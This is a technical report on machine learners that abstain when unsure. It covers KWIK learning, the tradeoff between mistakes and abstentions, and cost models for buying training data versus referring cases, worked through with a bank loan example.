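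Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give an optimal deterministic algorithm for problems with two possible labels and no noise. When no mistakes are allowed, it abstains exactly when the remaining candidates disagree, as enumeration does, so no deterministic learner can abstain less than enumeration in the worst case. That worst case may still be much smaller than |H| − 1 abstentions. They also define the extended Littlestone's dimension of a hypothesis class, which measures how many abstentions an opponent can force. For four cutoff rules like the bank's, it is 3. Li and colleagues had left the search for such a dimension as an open problem.

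Computing time is a separate difficulty. A learner that stores every candidate may need exponential memory, as Balsubramani notes. The linear-algebra method avoids this because the learner stores only the labels it has seen, at most d, and never lists the possible weights.

### The price of noise

With noisy observations, a single one can't rule out a candidate. Suppose the learner has to state the probability that a bent coin lands heads. It abstains on the first T tosses, records the results and then reports the share of heads for the rest of the run. A standard inequality for averages, Hoeffding's bound, shows that the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

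T ≥ (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs 185 abstentions. For ε = 0.01, it needs about 18,400, because ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many tosses. Extra certainty requires far fewer additional abstentions. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001, with ε still at 0.1, raises the number from 185 to about 380.

KWIK guarantees only that the stated probability is accurate, so a bank that uses it to learn repayment rates still has to weigh the costs of its errors when deciding whether to lend.

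Noise makes linear prediction harder too. Without noise, the learner abstains at most d times. For the noisy case, Li and colleagues cite an algorithm by Strehl and Littman whose bound on abstentions grows as d³/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm answers with an ordinary least-squares fit only when two measures of certainty are both high: how many earlier observations lie close to the new input, and how suitable those observations are for a least-squares estimate. Otherwise it abstains and collects another noisy observation.

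The number of abstentions is that high partly because the inputs can depend on what the learner does. Balsubramani reports a bound that grows only as d/ε² if the opponent must fix the inputs in advance. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 abstentions instead of 10 million. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2012) later improved on the larger bound with a KWIK algorithm and applied it to reinforcement learning.

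### Building a large learner from small ones

Li and colleagues show how to combine small KWIK learners, such as the one for a coin, into larger ones. One of their rules applies when the inputs fall into k separate groups, each with its own learner. The combined learner passes each input to the learner for its group and returns that learner's output. The total number of abstentions is at most the sum of the individual bounds. The chance of any failure stays below δ if each learner's chance of failure is below δ/k.

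For an MDP, the combined learner can treat each transition probability as a separate coin. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 coins. For an overall δ of 0.05, each coin gets a δ of 0.00025. At ε = 0.1, this raises the bound for each coin from 185 abstentions to 450, so the bound for all 200 coins is 90,000.

That total overstates how much experience an agent needs. Each time the agent takes an action, it sees which of the ten states comes next, which counts as one toss of each of the ten coins for that state and action. There are 20 combinations of state and action, so 20 × 450 = 9,000 steps are enough if they are spread evenly across those combinations.

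Li and colleagues use other combination rules to stack four levels of learners for MDPs whose states consist of several variables. Coin learners are at the bottom, and the learner at the top identifies which variables affect which. The result does the same job as an existing algorithm but is simpler and more efficient.

### Simple rules with enormous bounds

Suppose that exactly one of 2ⁿ possible inputs is positive and H contains one candidate for each possibility. A mistake-bound learner can always answer "negative" until it is wrong, which happens at most once. A KWIK learner can't answer "negative" for a new input that might be the positive one. Balsubramani notes that in the worst case it abstains 2ⁿ − 1 times.

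For n = 20, that is 1,048,575 abstentions to avoid one mistake. If an error costs the bank $5,000 and a referral costs $100, the bank would spend about $105 million on referrals to save $5,000. Avoiding every error makes sense here only if one error is worse than a million abstentions.

Ordinary rules can contain this example, including conjunctions, which have the form "approve if A and B and C hold". Li and colleagues state that a mistake-bound learner can learn any conjunction of n yes-or-no variables with at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions.

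To see why, suppose the variables are arranged in n/2 pairs and the hidden rule requires a particular variable from each pair to be true. The opponent sends only inputs in which exactly one variable of each pair is true. Such an input satisfies the rule only if it matches the hidden choice in every pair, so only one of the 2^(n/2) possible inputs is positive. With 40 variables, the KWIK learner may have to abstain about a million times, while the mistake-bound learner makes at most 41 mistakes.

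Some simple classes have no KWIK bound. Suppose the bank's cutoff k can be any real number instead of a whole number from 1 to 10. The learner knows that the cutoff lies between the highest ratio at which an applicant has defaulted and the lowest at which one has repaid. An opponent can always send another applicant from inside that gap, and whatever happens to the loan, a smaller gap remains, so a KWIK learner would abstain forever. The class is also hard for a mistake-bound learner, which can be wrong about every one of these applicants. It is easy for a PAC learner, because random applicants soon narrow the gap so much that few others fall into it.

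In *Reliable prediction*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) considers a system that predicts how humans would answer questions, in settings where new cases may not resemble the training data and one mistaken prediction could be catastrophic. PAC bounds aren't good enough there, but KWIK seems to offer what such a system needs. With 100 expert predictors, for example, the system could answer when all the experts with good records roughly agree, and ask a human otherwise. But Taylor, too, notes that it is hard to prove KWIK-learnability for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

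Enumeration doesn't help much with larger models. A neural network with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power 16,000 possible settings, and a bound of that size guarantees nothing in practice. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* uses a framework that combines KWIK with mistake-bound learning, for agents that learn partly from a teacher.

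### When the truth lies outside H

The bank could restore a finite bound by rounding the cutoff to the nearest tenth. There are 91 such cutoffs from 1 to 10, so the learner would abstain at most 90 times. But if the true cutoff is 3.14, it is no longer in H, and the learner will give confident wrong answers to some applicants near the cutoff.

A learner can be certain and wrong if H leaves out the true function, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. A learner has seen that the input 2 gives 2 and the input 8 gives 4. If H contains only straight lines, the line through these points is y = x/3 + 4/3, so the learner is certain that the input 1 gives 5/3. If H contains only distances from a hidden point on the number line, the point must be 4, and the learner is equally certain that the input 1 gives 3, which is correct in the example. Li and colleagues run both learners side by side and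 abstain when they disagree, which exposes the error. A learner that considered only lines would answer 5/3 and, because it had answered, would never see the correct value.

Under the formal definition, if the target lies outside H, the learner must still respect its bound on abstentions, but its answers no longer have to be accurate. It would be safer to let the learner abstain more often but still require accurate answers. A learner that uses enumeration may eventually eliminate every candidate and discover that H does not contain the target, but it can eliminate candidates only when it abstains. Li and colleagues list the case where the target lies outside H as an open problem and call it a particular concern for applications to real data.

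*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) allows the best candidate in H to be somewhat wrong. According to *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021), the learner knows a number Δ such that some candidate is always within Δ of the truth. The learner's answers may then be off by slightly more than 2Δ. If the best available model of repayment is wrong by up to 5 percentage points, the learner's answers may be wrong by about 10.

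A modified enumeration algorithm shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose H is finite and the observations have no noise. If all remaining candidates lie within 2Δ of one another on the new input, the learner answers with the midpoint of their range. The best candidate is within Δ of that midpoint and within Δ of the truth, so the answer is off by at most 2Δ. If the candidates are more spread out, the learner abstains and sees the true value. The highest and lowest candidates can't both be within Δ of that value, so the learner eliminates at least one. The best candidate always survives, so the learner again abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

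So in this simple case the weaker assumption reduces accuracy but doesn't add abstentions. Szita and Szepesvári found that learning can be substantially slower in general, even for simple problems. They also proved that an efficient learner of this kind still produces an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, the learner must be given Δ. If its owner sets Δ too low, the learner may eliminate the best candidate and again present false predictions as certain.

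Other researchers have dropped the requirement that every answer be accurate. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) shows that an agent can find a near-optimal policy even when no model in its class matches the real system exactly, as long as one is good enough. The method uses no-regret learners, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed candidate in hindsight. These learners don't have to abstain, so the agent can choose good actions without stating when its model is unreliable. This is enough when only the average result matters, but it doesn't prevent a single disastrous prediction.

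*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* questions KWIK's assumption that abstentions are only a temporary part of learning. Some loan files may be so ambiguous that the bank should always send them to the clerk. The paper therefore compares the learner with rules that may also abstain, and it doesn't assume that the class contains a rule that is always right.

A margin of 2Δ makes little sense for yes-or-no answers, which are either right or wrong, so Zhang and Chaudhuri instead assume that the truth differs from some candidate in H on at most l inputs. For instance, a credit rule might be correct for all but three unusual applicants. They prove that for some finite classes, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times must make at least l mistakes in the worst case. The exceptions could be anywhere, so an opponent can wait until the learner stops abstaining and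 then present them.

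## Accepting a few mistakes to abstain less

A KWIK learner may have to abstain a million times to avoid a single mistake. Sayedi and colleagues let the learner make up to k mistakes and ask how few abstentions it then needs. Allowing no mistakes gives KWIK learning, while allowing enough of them gives mistake-bound learning, where the learner never has to abstain. For any finite class H of yes-or-no rules, they found that allowing one mistake cuts the worst-case number of abstentions from about |H| to about √(2|H|).

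Unlike a KWIK learner, this one sees the true answer after every round, so it always knows how much of its budget is left.

### Counting votes

As in enumeration, the learner keeps only the candidates that fit the data so far. For each new input, it counts how many of them predict each label. If at least s candidates predict the minority label, the learner abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the majority label.

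Suppose a bank has 100 candidate cutoffs for repayment and can tolerate one mistake, so s is 10. If 30 candidates predict that an applicant will default and 70 predict repayment, the learner abstains, and the outcome eliminates at least 30 candidates. If only 4 predict default, the learner answers "will repay". If that is wrong, only those 4 candidates remain, and the learner can finish by enumeration with at most 3 more abstentions.

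With a higher s, each abstention eliminates more candidates, but a mistake may leave more to eliminate one at a time. The total number of abstentions is at most roughly |H|/s + s, a bound that is smallest when s is the square root of |H|. For 100 candidates, the bound is then 20, compared with 99 when no mistakes are allowed.

For a budget of k mistakes, Sayedi and colleagues set s = |H|^(k/(k+1)) and prove by induction that the learner abstains at most

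(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

times. For k = 0, s is 1, so the learner abstains whenever any candidate disagrees. That is enumeration, which abstains fewer than |H| times. Now suppose the bound holds for a budget of k − 1. Before the first mistake, each abstention eliminates at least s candidates, so there are at most |H|/s = |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. A mistake eliminates the majority and leaves fewer than s candidates. The learner then recalculates s for the smaller pool and a budget of k − 1, and by assumption it abstains at most k · s^(1/k) = k · |H|^(1/(k+1)) more times. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

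The same argument solves a well-known puzzle in which a tester wants to find the lowest floor of a building from which a dropped egg breaks. With one egg, the tester must go up from the first floor one floor at a time. With two eggs, the tester can go up in larger steps until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors skipped in the last step. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake and a surviving drop to an abstention. A learner with a budget of k mistakes is like a tester with k + 1 eggs, because after using up the budget the learner can still proceed by enumeration, as the tester does with the last egg.

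*Egg Drop Problems* (Cao, Chen and Miller, 2025) uses equal steps and gets the same formula, which gives a bound of 12 drops for 2 eggs and 36 floors. *The Egg-Drop Numbers* (Boardman, 2004) lowers this to 8 by shrinking the steps, dropping the first egg from floors 8, 15, 21, 26, 30, 33, 35 and 36. Each time the first egg survives, the second has one fewer floor to check if the next drop breaks the first, so the total never exceeds 8. Sayedi and colleagues similarly reduce the bound for one mistake from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|) by adjusting s every round.

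### Choosing the budget

The table applies the bound to a class of a million candidates. The last two columns give the worst-case total loss, measured in abstentions, for two different penalties per mistake.

| Mistakes allowed (k) | Abstentions, at most | Total cost if a mistake costs 100 abstentions | Total cost if a mistake costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 12,000 |
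| 2 | 300 | 500 | 20,300 |
| 3 | 126 | 426 | 30,126 |
| 4 | 79 | 479 | 40,079 |
| 5 | 60 | 560 | 50,060 |
| 19 | 0 | 1,900 | 190,000 |

The refined rule reduces the 2,000 abstentions for one mistake to about 1,414. In the last row, the learner always follows the majority, so each mistake at least halves the number of candidates. Twenty halvings would leave less than one candidate, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

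Allowing one mistake saves about 998,000 abstentions. A second saves another 1,700, a third 174 and a fourth 47. Another mistake is worth allowing as long as the abstentions it saves are together worse than the mistake. If a mistake is as bad as 100 abstentions, it is best to allow three, and if it is as bad as 10,000, it is best to allow one. At the loan desk, an error costs $5,000 and a referral $100, so a mistake costs as much as 50 abstentions. Allowing three mistakes is again best, with a worst-case cost of about $27,600, compared with $100 million for a learner that may never be wrong.

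Sayedi and colleagues don't calculate these costs for their general algorithm. The calculation here is simple arithmetic on their bound, and it compares upper limits on the cost. An actual run may cost far less, and the budget with the lowest upper limit may not have the lowest true worst case.

### When a small budget is too small

Zhang and Chaudhuri worked out the true worst case, which they call the extended Littlestone's dimension. ELdim(H, k) is the number of rounds on which an opponent can force a deterministic learner with a budget of k mistakes to be wrong or to abstain. Whenever the remaining candidates disagree, their optimal learner considers what would remain after a wrong answer or an abstention. Both would leave fewer candidates, and a wrong answer would also reduce the budget to k − 1. The learner computes the dimension in each case and picks the output whose worst case is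 smallest.

For a finite class, they prove that the dimension is at most the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k+1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from t. Apart from the first term, which is always 1, the left-hand side is Boardman's formula for the number of floors that a tester can cover with t drops and k + 1 eggs. For a million candidates, it gives 1,413 rounds for k = 1, 181 for k = 2, 70 for k = 3 and 31 for k = 5, with mistakes and abstentions counted together. If the candidates are cutoffs, an opponent can force exactly these numbers. The best budgets at the two prices are still three mistakes and one, with worst-case costs of 367 and 11,412.

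Other classes don't show this smooth decline. Suppose that at most three accounts, out of an unlimited number, are fraudulent. If the learner is allowed three mistakes, it can call every new account honest and never abstain. If it is allowed only two, an opponent can make it abstain forever, just as it could if no mistakes were allowed.

If the best candidate in H is wrong on up to l inputs, the mistake budget k must be at least l. Zhang and Chaudhuri's bound on mistakes and abstentions together is then e(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1−l)), where e is about 2.72. With a million candidates and l = 3, the bound is a useless 11 million or so for k = 3, but falls to about 1,630 for k = 5 and 245 for k = 8.

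### A fast algorithm for one kind of rule

Counting votes takes too long when H is very large. With n yes-or-no variables, there are 2ⁿ monotone disjunctions, which are rules of the form "A or C or F". Suppose a house has n appliances, some of them faulty, and the circuit breaker trips whenever a faulty one is on. Each evening, the learner sees which appliances are on and predicts whether the breaker will trip.

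Sayedi and colleagues give a fast algorithm that sorts the appliances into faulty, sound and unknown. If a faulty appliance is on, the learner predicts a trip, and if every appliance that is on is sound, it predicts no trip. Both answers are certain. In the remaining cases, at least one unknown appliance is on:

- If there is exactly one, the learner abstains, and the outcome shows whether that appliance is faulty.
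- If there are two or more, the learner predicts a trip. If the breaker holds, all of them must be sound.

Each mistake therefore settles at least two appliances, and each abstention settles one. The learner makes at most n/2 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it abstains at most n − 2M times. With 40 appliances, it might make 20 mistakes and never abstain, or make 5 mistakes and abstain 30 times. The standard bound for a learner that always answers is 40 mistakes. If an abstention is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the worst case falls from the equivalent of 40 mistakes to the equivalent of 20.

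Every mistake this algorithm makes is a false alarm, because it predicts "no trip" only when it is certain. That suits an owner who worries mainly about missed trips.

A second algorithm also stores pairs of appliances of which at least one must be faulty. It makes at most n/3 mistakes and abstains at most 3n/2 − 3M times. *Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2013) showed that a fast algorithm can limit mistakes to any fixed fraction of n while its abstentions grow only in proportion to n. *The “Knows What It Knows” Learning Model and Extensions* (Flemotomos, 2018) is a student report that works through the proof. It gives a bound of order r · 4^(r+1) · n abstentions for n/r mistakes, so the factor in front of n is 768 for r = 3 and about 42 million for r = 10.

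Demaine and Zadimoghaddam also proved that if the number of mistakes grows more slowly than n/log n, the number of abstentions must grow faster than any polynomial in n. A fixed limit of three mistakes therefore leads to too many abstentions for large disjunctions. With 100 variables, the general bound for three mistakes is about 134 million abstentions.

A linear separator classifies an input by whether a weighted sum of its features is positive. There are infinitely many linear separators, so the learner can't count the candidates. Sayedi and colleagues instead sample at random from the weights that still fit the data and count the votes in that sample. This works if every input lies at least a certain margin from the boundary. With ten features, inputs of length 1 and a margin of 0.1, their bound for the learner, ignoring constants, is roughly 37,000 abstentions if it may make five mistakes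 and 1,100 if it may make ten.

### Weaker opponents and one-sided budgets

These bounds assume that an adversary picks every input, which is harsher than the conditions in most applications. In 2024, Goel and colleagues proposed a milder model in which some inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and an adversary inserts the others. The learner doesn't know which are which, but the labels are always correct. Mistakes count on every input, while abstentions count only on the random ones, since abstaining on an inserted input does no harm.

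Real-valued cutoffs are learnable in this model, although no finite budget is enough to learn them against a full opponent. The relevant measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for cutoffs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, show that when d = 1, a learner that knows the distribution makes at most 48 mistakes in a million rounds and, on average, at most two abstentions that count.

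Learners that don't know the distribution make many more mistakes and abstentions. If the adversary has to choose its insertions in advance, Blanchard and colleagues' learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) abstentions that count over T rounds, where the owner picks α. For d = 1 and a million rounds, that is about 1,000 of each, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions, ignoring constants. An earlier algorithm, from *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), would make around 32,000 of each. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that for some classes with d = 1, no learner can bring the total below the order of √T without knowing the distribution, so there is little room to improve on Blanchard and colleagues' total.

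An owner can also limit only the worse kind of mistake. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study programs that learn to check a language model's reasoning step by step. Accepting a wrong step is worse than rejecting a correct one, because later steps may build on the error, whereas the model can try again after a rejection. They therefore limit the number of wrongly accepted steps and minimize the total number of mistakes within that limit. For some classes of checkers, allowing one more wrongly accepted step eliminates arbitrarily many wrongful rejections.

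### Which case goes wrong

A mistake budget makes sense only if the system's owner can tolerate at least one mistake. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and starts executing that branch early. A wrong prediction wastes some computation, and the correct branch is soon known. A budget is much harder to justify when a single mistake is irreversible.

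The budget limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not which cases they fall on. If a bank's loans range from $1,000 to $1 million, all three of its mistakes could be on million-dollar loans, because the voting rule doesn't depend on the stakes. A worst-case calculation should use the cost of an error on the largest loan, which may make a smaller budget better. The bank could instead allow guesses only on small loans and abstain on large ones unless all the remaining candidates agree. But an opponent who sends only large loans could then force as many abstentions as if the budget were zero.

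A large majority among the remaining candidates doesn't make a guess safe either. If 999 of 1,000 candidates predict repayment, the chance of repayment isn't necessarily 99.9 percent, because the candidates may not be equally likely to be true. The learner can at least distinguish its guesses from its certain answers, and an owner could have it label the guesses.

Finally, the learner has to find out when it is wrong, which it can't do for applicants the bank turns away. If it wrongly predicts that one of them would default, it can't eliminate any candidate hypotheses, so it can repeat the mistake with similar applicants and exceed its mistake budget without anyone noticing.

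## Buying more training data instead: Weiss and Tian's cost model

The learners in the last two sections get their data one case at a time, by abstaining or by making mistakes. A bank could instead buy old loan records with known outcomes, train a better classifier and use it to classify every application. Those records cost money too, so the bank has to decide how many to buy.

### Counting every cost

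Utility-based data mining considers the cost of data and the cost of errors together. According to the announcement of the first *Workshop on Utility-Based Data Mining* (2005), early work on prediction assumed a fixed amount of training data and tried only to maximize accuracy. Later researchers studied the costs of data and of errors, but mostly in isolation. Minimizing each cost separately may not minimize the total, because a cheap training set can lead to expensive errors.

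Weiss and Tian add the two costs together:

total cost = n · c_tr + e · |S| · c_err

Here n is the number of training examples, c_tr the price of one example, e the classifier's error rate and c_err the cost of one error. S is the set of new cases the classifier will answer while in use, and |S| is their number. The buyer pays the first term once, while the second grows with every case.

One of their illustrations uses the Adult data set, where the task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A classifier trained on 1,500 examples has an error rate of 15.8 percent. If each training example costs 1, each error costs 1,000 and there are 100 cases to classify, the total cost is 1,500 + 0.158 × 100 × 1,000 = 17,300.

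Weiss and Tian didn't know |S| for any of their data sets, so they set it to 100 throughout. This loses nothing, because only the product of |S| and c_err matters. A cost ratio of 1:50,000 between an example and an error is less extreme than it sounds, since it is equivalent to a ratio of 1:50 for a classifier that will answer 100,000 cases. With |S| at 100, a ratio of 1:50,000 means that it is worth buying up to 50,000 examples to reduce the error rate by one percentage point.

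Examples can be expensive even when the raw data is free. To classify phone lines as residential or business, an analyst has to sort billions of call records and combine them into one example per line. A poker player may have only 50 or 100 hands to learn an opponent's habits, and each hand costs money. The model assumes that all examples cost the same and that the buyer can't choose which ones to get.

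### How much data was worth buying

In their 2006 experiments, Weiss and Tian used C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on ten data sets of 690 to 21,281 examples. They set aside a random quarter of each data set for testing, trained on varying amounts of the rest and averaged the results over 20 runs.

On the Adult dataset, accuracy rose quickly at first and then very slowly, from 85.0 percent with 4,500 training examples to 85.9 percent with all 15,960. The last 11,460 examples prevent 0.9 errors per 100 cases. If the model classifies 100 cases, buying them all pays off only if an error costs at least 12,700 times as much as a training example.

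The best training set size depends heavily on the cost ratio. It was 1,400 examples at 1:4,000, 5,000 at 1:5,000 and 6,500 at 1:7,500, and at 1:50,000 it was best to buy all the available examples. The jump from 1,400 to 5,000 is partly accidental, because accuracy dipped slightly just after 1,400 examples and errors had to become expensive enough to justify buying past the dip. At 1:1,000, buying all the examples would raise the total cost from 17,300 to about 30,000.

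A real buyer can't find the best training set size this way, because trying every size means paying for all the data. Weiss and Tian therefore tested progressive sampling. The buyer gets a small batch, trains a classifier, estimates its error rate and calculates the total cost, then buys another batch. The buyer stops the first time the total cost rises. This always overshoots by at least one batch, because the buyer has already paid for the batch that raised the total cost.

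In one version of progressive sampling, the buyer mostly adds 1,000 examples at a time. On the five largest data sets, its total cost was at most 8.5 percent above the best total whenever an error cost at least 500 times as much as an example. When an error cost no more than an example, the total was 53 to 116 percent above the best. On the Adult data set, the best purchase in that case was ten examples, but the buyer had already bought 50. Buying all the Adult data cost 131 percent more than progressive sampling when an error cost 500 times as much as an example, but 3 percent less when an error cost 50,000 times as much.

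Progressive sampling lost at 1:50,000 because it stopped too early. On Adult, it stopped at 7,000 examples for every ratio from 1:10,000 up. The published totals imply an error rate of 14.76 percent at 6,000 examples and 14.77 percent at 7,000. That increase is almost certainly noise, but it ended the buying. With more examples, the error rate would eventually have fallen to about 14.1 percent.

The formula also leaves out the cost of the test set, so it understates the total for a buyer who has to pay for those examples too. Measuring the error rate on Adult took 5,321 labeled examples, more than the best training set contained at many of the cost ratios.

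### Computing time and larger data sets

Weiss and Tian (2007), in *Maximizing classifier utility when there are data acquisition and modeling costs*, added the cost of training the classifier:

total cost = n · c_tr + CPU · c_time + e · |S| · c_err

CPU is the computing time and c_time is its price per unit. As computing gets more expensive, the best training set gets smaller. Doubling the training set each time also becomes better than adding equal batches, at least when errors are expensive enough to justify a large purchase, because doubling requires training fewer classifiers.

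The journal version used twelve data sets, the largest being forest-covertype with 581,012 examples. On the four largest, adding examples in equal batches usually came within 10 percent of the lowest total cost when an error cost at least 5,000 times as much as an example, and the worst gap was 16 percent. Weiss and Tian suggested ignoring changes in accuracy that aren't statistically significant, which should prevent some of the early stops.

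They also showed how to calculate the best size from a formula for the learning curve, which gives accuracy for each training set size. For forest-covertype, they approximated accuracy after x examples as

0.78 + 0.22 · x / (x + 120,000).

With 100 cases to answer and an error costing R times as much as an example, the total is x + 2,640,000 · R / (x + 120,000), in units of one example's price. Setting the derivative to zero gives

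x = √(2,640,000 · R) − 120,000.

Because of the square root, the best size grows more slowly than the error cost once the purchase is large. For R below about 5,500, the formula gives a negative number, which means buying nothing. For R = 50,000, it gives about 243,000 examples, whereas the best size in the experiments was 185,000. On the fitted curve, however, the total cost of buying 185,000 examples is less than 2 percent above the minimum.

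Extrapolating a curve from a small sample is riskier. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, report that small errors in the fitted curve can lead to buying far too much or far too little data. They consider a buyer who must reach a target score, such as a startup that pays $1 per image and loses $1 million in profit if its object detector doesn't reach the target within five years.

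Their method fits the curve many times to resampled results, which gives a probability distribution for the amount of data required. If the startup could buy only once, it should keep adding images until the chance that the next image is the one that reaches the target falls to one in a million. In their experiments, the method roughly halved the chance of missing the target compared with extrapolating a single curve. Explicit uncertainty is useful here because the buyer doesn't know how much data to get, even though the classifier never abstains.

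### What more data can and can't fix

Buying data has several advantages over abstention. The bank doesn't need clerks to handle referrals, no applicant has to wait, and the classifier's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated. The bank also pays for the data only once, whereas it pays for referrals as long as the classifier is in use.

More data can also correct errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, which a confidence threshold would let through. In *Learning with Labeling Induced Abstentions*, Amin, De Salvo and Rostamizadeh examined the errors of a partly trained linear classifier on the cod-rna data set. Some errors were close to the boundary between the two classes, but others were far from it, where the classifier was confident. Further training might correct some of these confident errors.

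However, Weiss and Tian's formula uses only an average error rate, so it can't identify which answers are unsafe. A classifier with an error rate of 14.1 percent might be equally unreliable on every case, or it might be perfect on 72 percent of cases and no better than a coin toss on the other 28 percent. The formula gives both classifiers the same total cost, but a bank could eliminate the second one's errors by sending that 28 percent of cases to a reliable clerk.

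Additional data also helps less as the learning curve flattens. Some errors will remain however much data the bank buys, because two people with identical census records can have different incomes. Preventing those errors requires new information about each person, which a clerk may be able to get.

### Adding abstentions to the bill

Neither of Weiss and Tian's papers includes abstentions, but the formula is easy to extend. If the classifier abstains on a share a of cases and has a selective risk of r on the rest, then

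total cost = n · c_tr + |S| · [a · c_abs + (1 − a) · r · c_err].

With a = 0, this is the original formula. Suppose a classifier trained on the same 1,500 Adult examples refers 20 percent of cases at a cost of 50 each and gets 9 percent of the others wrong. For 100 cases, the total cost is 1,500 for the data, 1,000 for the 20 referrals and 7,200 for the 7.2 errors, or 9,700 instead of 17,300.

The 9 percent is hypothetical but plausible. Amin and colleagues tested linear classifiers on a9a, a processed version of Adult (MaRDI portal, *a9a*, 2015). One classifier that requested labels for the 20 percent of cases it was least confident about had an error rate of 8.9 percent on the rest, although it had about 4,500 labels to learn from rather than 1,500.

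The table compares several options for 100 cases when an error costs 1,000.

| Option | Data | Referrals | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,500 examples, answer everything | 1,500 | 0 | 15,800 | 17,300 |
| Buy all 15,960 examples, answer everything | 15,960 | 0 | 14,100 | 30,060 |
| Buy 1,500, refer 20% at 50 each | 1,500 | 1,000 | 7,200 | 9,700 |
| Buy 1,500, refer 20% at 200 each | 1,500 | 4,000 | 7,200 | 12,700 |
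| Refer everything at 50 each | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Refer everything at 200 each | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

At 50 per referral, the cheapest option is to refer every case and do without the classifier. Chow's threshold would be 0.95 at that price. A calibrated classifier that is wrong on 9 percent of its answers must be giving many of them with less confidence than that. The total of 9,700 is therefore attractive only if the staff can't handle many more than 20 cases in every 100.

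At 200 per referral, no such limit is necessary, because referring a fifth of the cases is cheaper than answering them all or referring them all. The same is true for any price between about 109 and 430. Above 430, the 20 referrals cost more than the 8.6 errors they prevent.

More data couldn't produce the same saving. At 50 per referral, errors and referrals together cost 8,200. A classifier that answered every case would need an error rate of 8.2 percent to match that, but training on the full Adult training set only lowers the error rate to 14.1 percent.

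With 100,000 cases instead of 100, the data costs almost nothing relative to the total. Buying all of it reduces the total from about $15.8 million to $14.1 million, if the unit is a dollar. Referring 20 percent of cases at $50 each reduces it to about $8.2 million. The bank should do both, since the extra data is cheap and may further reduce errors among the answered cases.

### When an abstention also buys a label

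So far, this report has treated a referral only as a way to prevent a possible error. In KWIK learning, an abstention also supplies a training example from a part of the problem where the learner can't yet predict reliably. The bank should therefore subtract the value of that example from the cost of the referral.

An example of this kind can be worth much more than one bought at random. In the earlier example where the bank's cutoff can be any real number, the learner abstains only on applicants inside the gap its labels leave open. If applicants arrive at random, half on each side of the cutoff, it abstains on about 14 of the first 1,000 on average. Buying those 14 labels narrows the gap as much as buying all 1,000, because the learner could already predict the other 986 outcomes with certainty.

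Active learning applies the same idea when the learner can choose its examples. With all 1,000 applicants on file, an active learner could request the label of the middle one and then keep halving the remaining range, which takes at most 10 labels. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, showed a general way to turn a classifier that rarely abstains and never errs into an active learner that needs few labels. Their result covers learners that see one case at a time, and it requires that the data has no noise and the true function belongs to H.

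The two approaches still have different aims. An active learner requests a label to learn from it, while a bank refers a loan application to avoid an expensive mistake. An unusual million-dollar application may be worth referring even if the bank never sees another like it. A common type of small loan may be worth labeling because the label improves predictions about later applicants, even though an error on any one of these loans would do little harm.

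In *Selective Data Acquisition for Machine Learning*, Attenberg, Melville and colleagues describe two ways to choose which examples to label. Uncertainty sampling picks the examples on which the current model is least certain, much as a confidence threshold does. It takes little computation, but it tends to pick outliers that do little to improve the model on ordinary cases, and it has no natural way to account for differences in price. The expected-utility method estimates how much each possible label would improve the model, weights these gains by their probabilities and divides by the cost of the label. This is closer to what the bank wants, but it can require training a new model for every possible label of every candidate example.

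Active learning also often lacks a rule for when to stop. Weiss and Tian point out that their cost analysis could supply one if an active learner produced the learning curve. The buyer would stop when another batch of labels cost more than it saved by preventing errors.

Amin and colleagues combine the two purposes of a label. In their example, a video site has a limited number of human reviewers. When a reviewer checks a video, the site gets a training label and no longer needs the classifier's answer for that video. On eight of ten data sets, the best method chose cases using both the classifier's uncertainty and a second model that predicted the classifier's mistakes. On Adult, one of the two exceptions, uncertainty alone worked better.

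*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) studies a similar choice. For each case, the learner either buys the label or predicts it, and it tries to buy as few labels as possible while keeping its overall error rate below a set limit with high probability.

### Why the bank must also check answered cases

If the bank sees outcomes only for the applications its classifier refers, it can't directly measure how often the classifier is wrong on the ones it answers. Amin and colleagues therefore have their learner request some labels for cases it would otherwise answer. They prove that, for some data, the share of cases on which a learner requests labels during training must be on the order of the normal referral rate plus the best achievable selective risk. With rates of 20 and 9 percent, that suggests about 29 requests per 100 cases, ignoring constants. At 50 each, the nine extra requests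 would cost another 450.

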